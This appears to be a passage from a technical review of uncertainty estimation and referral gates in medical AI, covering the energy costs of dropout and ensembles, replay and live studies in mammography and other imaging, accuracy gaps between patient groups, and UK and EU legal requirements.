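*HoliBench* (2026) found that energy use rose linearly with running time on all four devices it tested, which ranged from small ones to servers. Thirty passes in a row should therefore use about 30 times the energy of one. *Intelligence per Iteration* (2026) supports this kind of estimate. In models that run the same layers repeatedly, measuring one iteration predicted the energy of two to four to within 4.1%. Estimates from operation counts and the device's rated power were too low by a factor of up to 97. Measuring one pass on the actual device and multiplying by the number of passes is therefore more reliable.

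Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, used this approach for a wearable heart monitor. Every ten seconds, a classifier on a microcontroller has to assess a new stretch of the signal. Some recordings are too noisy to read or show a disease missing from the training data, and the device should reject these. The table gives the energy that a small version of the classifier would need per day, on the main processor and on a built-in accelerator for neural networks:

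| Method | Main processor | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 15 J | 1.1 J |
| Ensemble of 5 | 76 J | 5.5 J |
| Ensemble of 10 | 151 J | 11 J |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 454 J | 33 J |
| Separate filter, then one pass if accepted | 17–60 J | 1.5–8.4 J |

Ibrahim and colleagues cite a wireless heart patch that consumes 1 milliwatt in total, or 86 J a day. Dropout alone would use five times that much energy on the main processor. The full-size classifier takes about two seconds per pass on that processor, so only four passes fit between recordings. Dropout with 20 or 30 passes took 41 to 61 seconds. On the accelerator, every configuration finished before the next recording.

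The filter in the last row is a small network that learns what acceptable recordings look like and runs before the classifier. If it uses energy E_f and rejects a share r of recordings, and one classifier pass uses E_c, the average cost is

E_f + (1 − r)·E_c.

This is less than the energy used by S passes if E_f/E_c < S − 1 + r. With 30 passes, the filter would save energy even if it used as much as 29 classifier passes. Compared with a single pass, it saves energy only if E_f < r·E_c, which was not true for the small classifier on the main processor.

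The filter did not lead to clearly worse decisions than dropout or ensembles. Ibrahim and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the system diagnosed an acceptable recording correctly or rejected an unsuitable one. Across four tests, each with a different disease left out of training, the share of correct decisions was 62–65% with the filter, 60–63% with dropout and 62–63% with ensembles. These figures are optimistic because they use the rejection threshold that worked best on the test data. Whether the filter or dropout was better at detecting the left-out disease depended on the disease. The best AUROC for enlarged heart muscle was 0.78 with the filter and 0.69 with dropout, but for changes in one segment of the heartbeat it was 0.66 with the filter and 0.74 with dropout.

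### Cheaper designs and what they give up

Several designs approximate an ensemble with less computation. One shares the early layers and repeats only the last part of the network. *probly* describes a version with ten separately trained final layers on one shared network, which takes little more computation than a single pass. The final layers can't recover a difference between inputs that the shared layers have discarded. Dropout before the last layer has the same weakness, and it gave poor uncertainty estimates on shifted images.

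BatchEnsemble shares one weight matrix W in each layer and gives member i two short vectors, r_i and s_i. The member's weights are W multiplied, entry by entry, by the matrix r_i·s_iᵀ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 1.008 million. BatchEnsemble reduces storage much more than computation, because each member still has to process the input. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, training took 15 minutes for one network, 61 for BatchEnsemble and 75 for four separate networks.

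BatchEnsemble's members were also nearly identical. On familiar images, their disagreement (mutual information) was 0.002, against 0.037 for separate networks. BatchEnsemble's ECE was 0.032, barely better than the single network's 0.034. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), however, reports that the method matched deep ensembles on tables and time series, with fewer parameters and in less time. The method's inventors also got better results on images, using larger networks and longer training. An operator can check whether the members are too similar by measuring how often they disagree.

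A multi-output network takes several inputs at once and gives an answer for each. During training the inputs are different cases, which encourages the network to develop separate paths. In use, the operator feeds it several copies of the same case and averages the answers from a single pass. Packed-Ensembles build in this separation by dividing the layers of a somewhat wider network into groups that don't exchange information. In both designs, the ensemble members share the capacity of one network, so each may be less accurate than a full network.

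In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) found no benefit from a four-member Packed-Ensemble on ImageNet. When at most 5% of automated answers could be wrong, the ensemble could automate 53.7% of images, compared with 54.2% for a single network. It also took 67.6 milliseconds per image instead of 39.7. They suggest that the network had too little spare capacity for so large a task.

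Distillation trains one network to reproduce an ensemble's predictions, so the gate needs only a single pass, but the operator still has to train the whole ensemble first. If the new network learns only the averaged probabilities, it loses the disagreement between members, although some versions are designed to reproduce that too. The new network also learns the ensemble's behaviour only on the inputs used for distillation, so it may not reproduce the ensemble's uncertainty on unfamiliar ones.

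*Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) keeps the dropout network and uses a more efficient sampling scheme to estimate the same average and spread. Reducing sampling error then takes less computation, but the scheme doesn't correct a spread that is too narrow on unfamiliar inputs.

### A two-stage gate

Extra passes can change the gate's decision only if they move a case across the threshold, which is most likely for cases already near it. A two-stage gate therefore runs every case once, with dropout off, and repeats only the cases near the threshold. If 15% of cases get 30 more passes, the average is

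1 + 0.15 × 30 = 5.5 passes per case,

instead of 31. Most cases get an answer after one pass, but the 15% have to wait for all 31 unless the passes run in parallel.

Xia and Bouganis tested this idea with two networks. The second network ran only on the 20% of images closest to the threshold, half on each side. They then set a new threshold on the resulting scores. The table gives the results on ImageNet:

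| Method | Coverage at 5% risk | Time per image on a CPU | Images per second on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 39.7 ms | 826 |
| Two-stage gate | 57.0% | 50.6 ms | 687 |
| Both networks on every image | 57.5% | 84.2 ms | 439 |

The two-stage gate achieved most of the ensemble's gain while taking about a quarter more time than a single network. Earlier systems sent every uncertain case to the second network. That improves overall accuracy but uses much of the extra computation on cases that the gate would refer anyway.

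The savings can shrink when the inputs change. Xia and Bouganis found that, in some cases, a larger share of unfamiliar images than familiar ones scored near the threshold, which slowed the system. If a new scanner raised the share of repeated cases from 15% to 50%, the average would rise from 5.5 to 16 passes. The operator can use new, unlabelled cases to narrow the range of scores that trigger repeated passes, but should plan for the higher load.

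A two-stage gate also misses confident errors. Suppose the first pass gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and eight of those errors have confidence well above the range that triggers repeated passes. The gate automates all eight, however good the second stage is. Inputs from novel classes also get through if the first pass gives them high confidence, even if an ensemble's members would have disagreed about them. To catch these cases, the operator needs a check that runs on every input, such as the heart monitor's filter.

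## Replays of recorded medical cases

In a replay, researchers run the model on old scans from patients whose outcomes are already known, then apply the gate. The model's answer counts for cases the gate automates, and the doctors' original decision counts for cases it refers. The replay therefore gives a result for the model and the doctors together, whereas most experiments score only the automated cases and don't show whether reviewers would have got the others right.

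Referred cases have the same decision with and without the gate, so they cancel out of the comparison. For cancer screening,

change in cancers found = (cancers the model finds among automated cases) − (cancers the doctors found among the same cases).

This makes a replay sensitive to small differences. It also requires assuming that doctors would read the difficult cases as they did before, even if a machine had handled the easy ones.

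### Dutch mammograms

Sarah Verboom's team at Radboud University Medical Center replayed 41,469 screening mammograms from 15,522 women in Utrecht, taken between 2003 and 2018. Two radiologists had read each mammogram. The team split the women into two equal groups, set its thresholds on the first and tested them on the second, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) from the Radiological Society of North America, whose journal published the study.

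The model gives each examination a malignancy score and an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty is low, the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination.

The team compared eight measures of uncertainty, some based on Monte Carlo dropout. The best was predictive entropy, calculated in bits from the average probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region of the breast. With two classes, a gate on this entropy is equivalent to a gate on top-class confidence for that region. Measuring disagreement between runs added little in the team's earlier work either. In *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024) ran a network repeatedly on 6,477 suspicious regions, skipping random layers each time, which is a variant of dropout. At the radiologists'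 specificity, the network recognised 92.1% of malignant regions. Among the most certain half, it recognised 96.9% when they measured certainty by the variance between runs and 97.1% when they used the entropy of the average.

The replay gave these results:

| | Double reading | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.7 | 6.6 |
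| Recalls per 1,000 examinations | 23.9 | 23.7 |

The model achieved this even though, at equal specificity, it found only 62.1% of cancers, against 69.2% for a single radiologist, according to AJMC, a managed care journal. On the examinations that the gate automated, the model's sensitivity was 85.4%, close to the 88.9% of double reading. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the model's uncertainty was high. The published rates imply that double reading found only about 64% of the cancers in those examinations.

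Most referrals did not correct an error by the model. If the model had decided every case, with its threshold set to find as many cancers as double reading, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, about 46 of them false alarms, and missed two or three cancers. Even if all of these errors were among the 619 examinations per 1,000 that the gate referred, the model would have been right on more than 90% of the referrals.

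The gate missed one cancer that screening had found, in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious in her mammogram, but the second did, and she was recalled after arbitration. She had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The entropy was 0.57, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.865 that the region was benign. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have referred her, along with many other women.

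One missed cancer among the roughly 20,700 examinations in the test half is weak evidence about the true miss rate. The usual 95% interval for a count of one extends up to 5.6, which would be about 270 missed cancers per million examinations.

### Who should decide on a recall

The model alone would have made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 per 1,000 examinations. Most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, so Verboom suggested that radiologists could also review the model's recalls. This would raise the share of examinations that radiologists read from 61.9% to only about 62.4%. It would not have caught the missed cancer, because the model had confidently classified that woman as not needing recall.

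The team also tried a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent the examinations with the highest malignancy scores to double reading. Radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of examinations under this rule to match double reading on cancers and recalls. Part of the difference is probably because the rule only lets the model send women home. A model that can also recall women may make up for a cancer it misses by finding one that both radiologists overlooked.

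### What a replay assumes about the doctors

The replay measured how many examinations radiologists would read, but not how much time or attention they would need. The uncertain examinations came more often from younger women with dense breasts and may take longer to read. If an automated examination would have taken a radiologist half as long to read as a referred one, removing 38.1% of the examinations would save only about 24% of the reading time.

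Small changes in how radiologists read could outweigh the model's measured effect. The referred examinations contained about 5.3 cancers per 1,000 screened women. If a workload of only difficult cases lowered the radiologists' sensitivity by three percentage points, they would miss another 0.16 cancers per 1,000 women, about three times the loss from the one missed cancer. They could also become more attentive and detect as many more, and only a live mammography programme can show which happens.

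Past decisions also affect which outcomes researchers know. The Dutch records include 34 interval cancers, which were diagnosed after a screening that had not found them, so the replay could credit a model for flagging cancers the radiologists had missed. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) replayed 1,612 MRI examinations from three hospitals but could not give such credit. Men whose scans looked clear to the radiologist had no biopsy, and the study counted them as free of significant cancer. If the model flagged a cancer that the radiologist had overlooked, the study therefore counted it as a false alarm.

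The model was an ensemble of 15 networks trained at a fourth hospital. The gate referred the scans on which their predictions varied most. Fransen and colleagues required the combined system to find at least as many cancers as the radiologists had, but let its specificity fall by up to ten percentage points, which means up to ten more false alarms for every 100 men without significant cancer. Under that rule, the gate could automate 20% of scans at the first hospital, 10% at the second and none at the third. When they allowed a fall of only five points, they found no statistically significant benefit at any hospital.

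The researchers increased the automated share in steps on the test scans, so even these modest savings may be overestimated. They also compared two confidence scores, the spread of the 15 predictions and the distance of their average from 0.5. Among the accepted scans, the AUROC for telling cancer from no cancer was 0.72 with both scores at the first hospital. It was higher with the spread at the second (0.78 versus 0.68) and the third (0.95 versus 0.91). However, the gate based on the spread accepted only about a third of the scans and the other gate about two thirds, so the advantage might disappear at equal coverage.

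### Diabetic eye disease

The longest series of tests on recorded images is for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can cause blindness. These tests measure performance on the cases the model keeps, but they don't add a doctor's reading for the rest, as a full replay would.

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks on images from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. They tested them on 53,576 further Kaggle images and on 1,200 from a separate collection, Messidor. For each image they ran 100 dropout passes and used the standard deviation of the outputs as the uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC for separating diseased from healthy eyes among the images that remained after referral:

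| Images | Counted as diseased | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

For mild disease on the Kaggle images, referring 20% of the images raised accuracy from about 87% to at least 90%. Per 100 images, the gate therefore caught at least 5 of about 13 errors, and up to 15 of its 20 referrals were images the network had classified correctly. Leibig and colleagues ranked the test images and referred a chosen share instead of fixing a threshold in advance, so their result measures the ranking but doesn't show whether a preset threshold would hold.

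They also report that the confidence of a single ordinary pass did worse than random referral for mild disease, and conclude that referral needs Bayesian methods. Their measure makes this comparison hard to interpret. AUROC among the remaining images can fall even when a gate works well. Suppose a model gives 100 healthy eyes a disease probability of 0.10, and gives 50 diseased eyes these probabilities:

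- 0.10 for 20 eyes
- 0.45 for 20 eyes
- 0.90 for 10 eyes

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model misses 40 diseased eyes. Referring the 20 eyes scored 0.45 catches half of these errors without sending any correctly classified eye for review, yet the AUROC for the remaining eyes falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Random referral would leave it at about 0.80. Comparing error counts at equal coverage would have been a better test. Ordinary confidence also worked as a guide to uncertainty in the one network that Leibig and colleagues took from another developer.

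The dropout scores picked out patients whom doctors would want to see. Some patients had one healthy and one diseased eye, so their overall diagnosis was unclear. At a cut-off of 0.2, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images and about 8% of the accepted ones. The scores were less useful for spotting images that weren't of eyes. Everyday photographs and Kaggle eye images had overlapping uncertainties, because uncertainty was often high for real eyes too. A separate detector, which measured how well a small network could reconstruct an image's internal features, distinguished the photographs more clearly.

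*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) sets up two harder tests for dropout, ensembles and other methods. In the first, networks train on 35,126 images from the United States and then classify 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment and are noisier. In the second, the training images show at most moderate disease, and the test adds 3,524 images of severe or more advanced disease.

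In the severity test, every added image shows a diseased eye, so the only possible error on these images is to call the eye healthy. A correct answer and a referral both send the patient to an eye specialist. Uncertainty about a severe case therefore does little harm, and the only dangerous outcome is a confident prediction of "healthy".

Band and colleagues score each method at every referral rate on familiar images, shifted images and a mixture of both. The separate scores are important because Indian images make up only 6.4% of the country test, so a gate could fail on most of them and still score well on the mixture. But the benchmark refers exactly the chosen share of each test set, so it doesn't test a fixed threshold. A gate with a threshold set on American images could refer a far larger or smaller share of Indian images than planned.

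### Lung cancer slides from other institutions

An operator can fix a threshold in advance by choosing a percentile of the uncertainty on development data. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* (2024) set its thresholds at the 90th and 95th percentiles for 883 lung nodules in a Danish screening trial. These thresholds refer 10% and 5% of similar nodules, whatever the model's error rate. If the share of nodules referred jumps at another hospital, the operator knows that something has changed.

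Another way to set the threshold is to choose the value that best separates right from wrong answers in the training data, then keep it fixed. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) did this with dropout in *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*. They repeatedly held back part of the training data to set their thresholds, and they criticise earlier studies that chose thresholds after seeing the uncertainties of the validation cases. They trained their networks on 941 tissue slides to distinguish two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

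They then tested the gate on lung cancers from two outside sources, a multi-institution collection called CPTAC and the Mayo Clinic, and on tumours from other organs. The last two columns follow from their figures, on the assumption that the network with dropout was as accurate overall as the ordinary one:

| Slides | Accuracy without a gate | Coverage | Accuracy of automated cases | Errors caught | Correct cases sent to review |
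|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, CPTAC | 85.3% | 66–87% | 97.5% | 85–89% | 0–25% |
| Lung, Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 71–94% | 100% | all | 0–25% |
| Squamous, other organs | 98.6% | 66.0% | 99.8% | about 90% | 33% |
| Adenocarcinoma, other organs | 76.3% | 59.4% | 95.2% | 88% | 26% |

Dolezal and colleagues report coverage for the two lung collections only as a range over training sets of different sizes. The upper limits in the table are lower than the upper ends of those ranges for CPTAC and slightly lower for the Mayo Clinic, because the gate can't automate more correct answers than the network produces.

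These are strong results for thresholds that nobody adjusted to the new slides, but whether the reviews are worthwhile still depends on the population. About half of the 998 referrals caught an error among adenocarcinomas from other organs, compared with only about 9 of 238 (just under 4%) among squamous cancers, where the network was already right on nearly all slides. The rate for squamous cancers is too low to justify the reviews even if an error is 20 times as bad as a review.

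Dolezal and colleagues also gave the network 4,015 tumours that were neither type of cancer, so every answer was wrong. The gate referred 78.5% of them and accepted the other 862. The researchers also mixed into the data artificial slides that were designed to look halfway between the two cancers and labelled at random. The gate accepted at most 0.8% of these, while still accepting between 71% and 93% of the real slides. Dropout was therefore much more reliable at recognising ambiguity between known classes than at recognising unknown ones.

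The gate also needed enough examples of both cancers. When one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data, the confident predictions were no better than those of an ordinary network without a gate.

### A threshold for each HER2 score

Shen and colleagues used dropout in a model that scores breast tissue as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ for HER2, a protein that guides the choice of cancer drugs. With 256 passes per sample, it is one of the more compute-intensive uses of dropout. They set a separate threshold for each score, which lets an operator require more certainty for some scores than for others. This is useful because a missed positive can deny a patient a suitable drug, while a false positive mainly leads to another test.

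Shen and colleagues required the ratio of confidence to its spread over the passes to be at least 12.1, 16.2, 11.6 or 21.2, depending on the predicted HER2 score. They chose these thresholds on validation data to catch more than 30% of errors while keeping as many correct answers as possible, then applied them unchanged to 412 samples from other patients.

The thresholds carried over well. The published percentages correspond to 333 correct and 79 wrong classifications by an ensemble of five networks. The gate referred 24 of the errors (30.4%) and 24 of the correct answers. Coverage was 88%, and accuracy was 84.9% on the automated samples, compared with 80.8% on all samples. The gate referred every 3+ sample that the model had scored as 0, the most serious kind of error.

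Half of the referrals caught an error, a rate so high that the gate must have referred too few cases for a high-risk decision. About 15% of the automated answers were still wrong. Results from a second, looser set of thresholds indicate how much a stricter gate might gain. The looser set referred about 16 errors and 12 correct answers, so moving to the main thresholds added 20 referrals, of which 8 caught an error. If an error is weighted 20 times as heavily as a review, the thresholds should be tightened under Chow's rule until only 5% of the added referrals catch an error, far below the 40% here.

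The test samples came from the same laboratory process as the training samples, and Shen and colleagues had already removed samples with poor staining or imaging faults. A gate in daily use would receive these flawed samples too, unless someone checked every sample first.

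## Live screening programmes and the handling of referred cases

Unlike a replay of past cases, a live programme shows what doctors do after software has sorted the cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

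The software, made by the company Vara, scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Its developers set two thresholds in advance, using older examinations. About 57% of examinations scored low enough for a "normal" tag, which radiologists could see in their worklist. Another 1.5% scored high enough for a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The remaining examinations had neither the tag nor the safety net.

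The programme did not automate any decisions. Two radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged as normal.

### What the German results show

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, some of which might never have caused harm.

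The adjustment matters because the examinations weren't randomly assigned. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some read the "normal" ones with it and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting examinations according to the radiologists involved and whether the software had tagged them as normal. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the software and found a difference of 0.8%, close to the expected zero. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a remaining bias of more than half the measured effect can't be ruled out.

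Radiologists found few cancers in examinations tagged normal. With the software, they found 20 in 154,891 tagged examinations. In the comparison group, they found 25 in 107,164, nearly twice the rate. Seeing the tag may have made radiologists less careful, but they recalled a slightly larger share of tagged women when they used the software, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Selection or chance could also account for the difference.

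Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The increase in cancers found would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the comparison group. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations. Their reading time would have fallen less, by about 43%, because they spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged examination and 67 seconds on each of the others. This calculation leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed, which may only be found in the two to three years after screening.

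### Whether live gates use the three methods

Eisemann and colleagues describe a score from a combination of convolutional networks but don't mention temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested an earlier version on old records and counted a prediction as confident whenever its score lay beyond one of the two thresholds.

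On 82,851 examinations from two new sites, the software alone found 84.6% of the cancers and a single radiologist found 87.2%. Under this simple rule, the software decided only the confident cases and the radiologist decided the rest. Together they found 89.8%, with fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone. Vara funded the study. The study included only cancers that screening had found, which leaves out any that both radiologists missed.

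A confidence threshold has also guided decisions during brain surgery. *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* describes Sturgeon, a neural network that identifies the tumour type from DNA sequenced during the operation. In 25 operations, it gave 18 diagnoses, all correct, and withheld the other seven because its confidence was too low. With only 18 diagnoses, the true error rate could be as high as about 15%. No live programme appears to have published results that isolate what temperature scaling, dropout or a deep ensemble contributed to its decisions.

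### One threshold on three machines

A threshold that works at one site can fail at another that uses different equipment. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations from three types of machine. The system scores each examination from 0 to 100. They compared one threshold for all machines, 23, with a separate threshold for each. The table counts only cancers that the original screening had found:

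| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers missed at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers missed at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

With the shared threshold, the system missed more than a third of the cancers imaged on the Philips machine. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few images from that machine. Separate thresholds reduced the total number of flagged examinations by almost a third and missed cancers from 16 to 14.

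Blum and colleagues consider the results on the Philips machine poor even with its own threshold, but their method of choosing thresholds may be partly responsible. They maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is the best choice if a missed cancer is (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the share of women with cancer. In this population, that ratio is about 173. A programme that gave missed cancers more weight than this would choose a lower threshold, which would flag more than 8.4% of the Philips examinations and might catch more cancers.

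The thresholds came from the same examinations that Blum and colleagues used to test them, and there were few cancers, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere. But the difference between machines is clear, and an operator could have noticed it from the share of examinations flagged on each machine, without knowing who had cancer.

### Trading workload against missed cancers

Even on a single machine, a gate that leaves more examinations unread will miss more cancers. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, measured this trade-off on 114,229 past mammograms from one US institution. Mirai, an openly available model, estimated each woman's risk of cancer within a year, and the simulated gate left low-scoring examinations unread. Radiologists had found 716 of the 864 cancers in the data.

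| Mirai threshold | Examinations left unread | Cancers lost that radiologists had found | Cancers still in the pile that radiologists had missed | Share of these they must now catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 2 | 147 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | impossible |

The last column follows from their figures. If L is the number of cancers lost, R the number of previously missed cancers among the examinations that radiologists still read, and f the share of those that they would now catch, the change in missed cancers is

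L − f·R.

Bernstein and colleagues conclude that a gate could remove 36% of the workload without any additional missed cancers. This assumes f = 0.3, because radiologists may do better when they read fewer examinations and a higher share of them contain cancer. They stress that this value is hypothetical. If f were zero, the same gate would lead to 30 more missed cancers, and more still if radiologists became less accurate when reading a harder set of cases.

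As the threshold rises, the gate misses more cancers for each additional examination it removes from radiologists' workload. Up to a threshold of 0.05, it misses one cancer that radiologists had found for every 1,371 examinations removed. Between 0.05 and 0.09 it misses one for every 553, and between 0.09 and 0.20 one for every 325. Leaving examinations unread would also have spared some healthy women a recall, avoiding 2,444 of the 9,176 false alarms at a threshold of 0.05.

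### Accuracy gaps between groups

Total errors can fall while one group of patients benefits little or is even worse off. Fluid around the lungs is usually treated with a chest tube, so a network that reads X-rays can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which networks learn such shortcuts, including one of chest X-rays. They used top-class confidence as the score and reported similar results with Monte Carlo dropout. In every dataset, a stricter threshold raised average accuracy but helped the least accurate group less than the others. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, automating only half of the cases raised accuracy from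 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

They explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence for a right answer and minus the confidence for a wrong one, on a scale where 0 means complete doubt. A gate with threshold τ automates a case if its margin m is at least τ or at most −τ, so the accuracy of the automated cases is

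P(m ≥ τ) / (P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)).

Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages, and the gate has a threshold of 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on automated cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 82.2% | 38% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

The gate cuts the error rate by more than 90% in the first group and about 40% in the second, but it makes the third group worse off. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. With two classes, temperature scaling can't narrow these gaps at a given coverage, because the gate still accepts the same cases.

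Their remedy is to train the network to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together, and stricter thresholds then helped the worst-performing group too, although small gaps remained on the X-rays. The method needs group labels during training, which many operators don't have. An operator with labels only for a test set can still measure coverage and selective risk for each group before using the gate.

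### How people and software agents respond to warnings

A referral helps only if whoever receives it decides better than the model would have. In the German programme, the safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts after they had judged an examination unsuspicious, and they changed their assessment in 1,077 cases. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so about 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them. Only later follow-up will show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

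The form of a warning can matter as much as its content. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) gave the output of a chest X-ray classifier to an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For each of eight possible findings in 500 cases, the agent either accepted the classifier's answer or asked for a further check, such as a second reading by a radiologist. In four conditions, the agent received either the prediction alone or the prediction with its spread over 30 dropout passes, presented either as raw numbers or as a yes-or-no warning. A small statistical model, fitted on separate cases, produced the warnings.

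Adding the dropout spread raised the AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors from 0.74 to 0.77. The agent caught 63% of the errors with the raw numbers, no better than a well-chosen threshold on the prediction alone, and 79% with the warning. Among findings with above-average dropout spread, it accepted a wrong answer in 8.5% with the raw numbers and 2.7% with the warning.

The warning's format caused that fall, since the agent had the dropout information in both conditions. The yes-or-no format also helped when the warning used only the prediction. Much of the improvement came from more referrals. The agent referred 84% of these uncertain findings with the warning and 66% with the raw numbers. If the error percentages refer to all uncertain findings, the error rate among accepted answers fell from 25% to about 17%. Had it stayed at 25%, the additional referrals alone would have lowered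 accepted wrong answers to about 4% of uncertain findings.

The agent mostly did what the warning implied, so the statistical model was in effect the gate. Applying the threshold directly is simpler for an operator than relying on an agent to interpret a standard deviation correctly. Hauke and colleagues used simulated requests and no human clinicians, and a newer agent might handle the raw numbers better.

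People may respond differently depending on whether they see an uncertain prediction. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of lending and criminal justice in the United Kingdom, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare withholding such predictions from the decision maker with showing them alongside a yellow flag. They argue that a flag preserves useful information but could give a biased reviewer an excuse to overrule a favourable prediction. They cite research in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. They did not run an experiment, and they consider it an open question whether flags improve decisions.

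### Legal requirements

A threshold can be unlawful in the United Kingdom even if it is the same for everyone. Sargeant and colleagues explain that withholding uncertain predictions may count as indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, for example through slower and less consistent decisions. The operator would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to reduce errors, and that recalibrating the model or flagging uncertain predictions would not achieve this with less harm.

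The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most fully automated decisions in the United Kingdom if people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records. A decision is exempt from these rules only if a person is meaningfully involved in it, and a reviewer who always agrees with the software may not meet that standard.

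The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in June 2024, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and to come with instructions that state their level of accuracy. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and guard against relying on it too much. These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not prescribe a calibration measure or a threshold for referral. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending that makers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance for relevant subgroups of patients, but such guidance is not binding.
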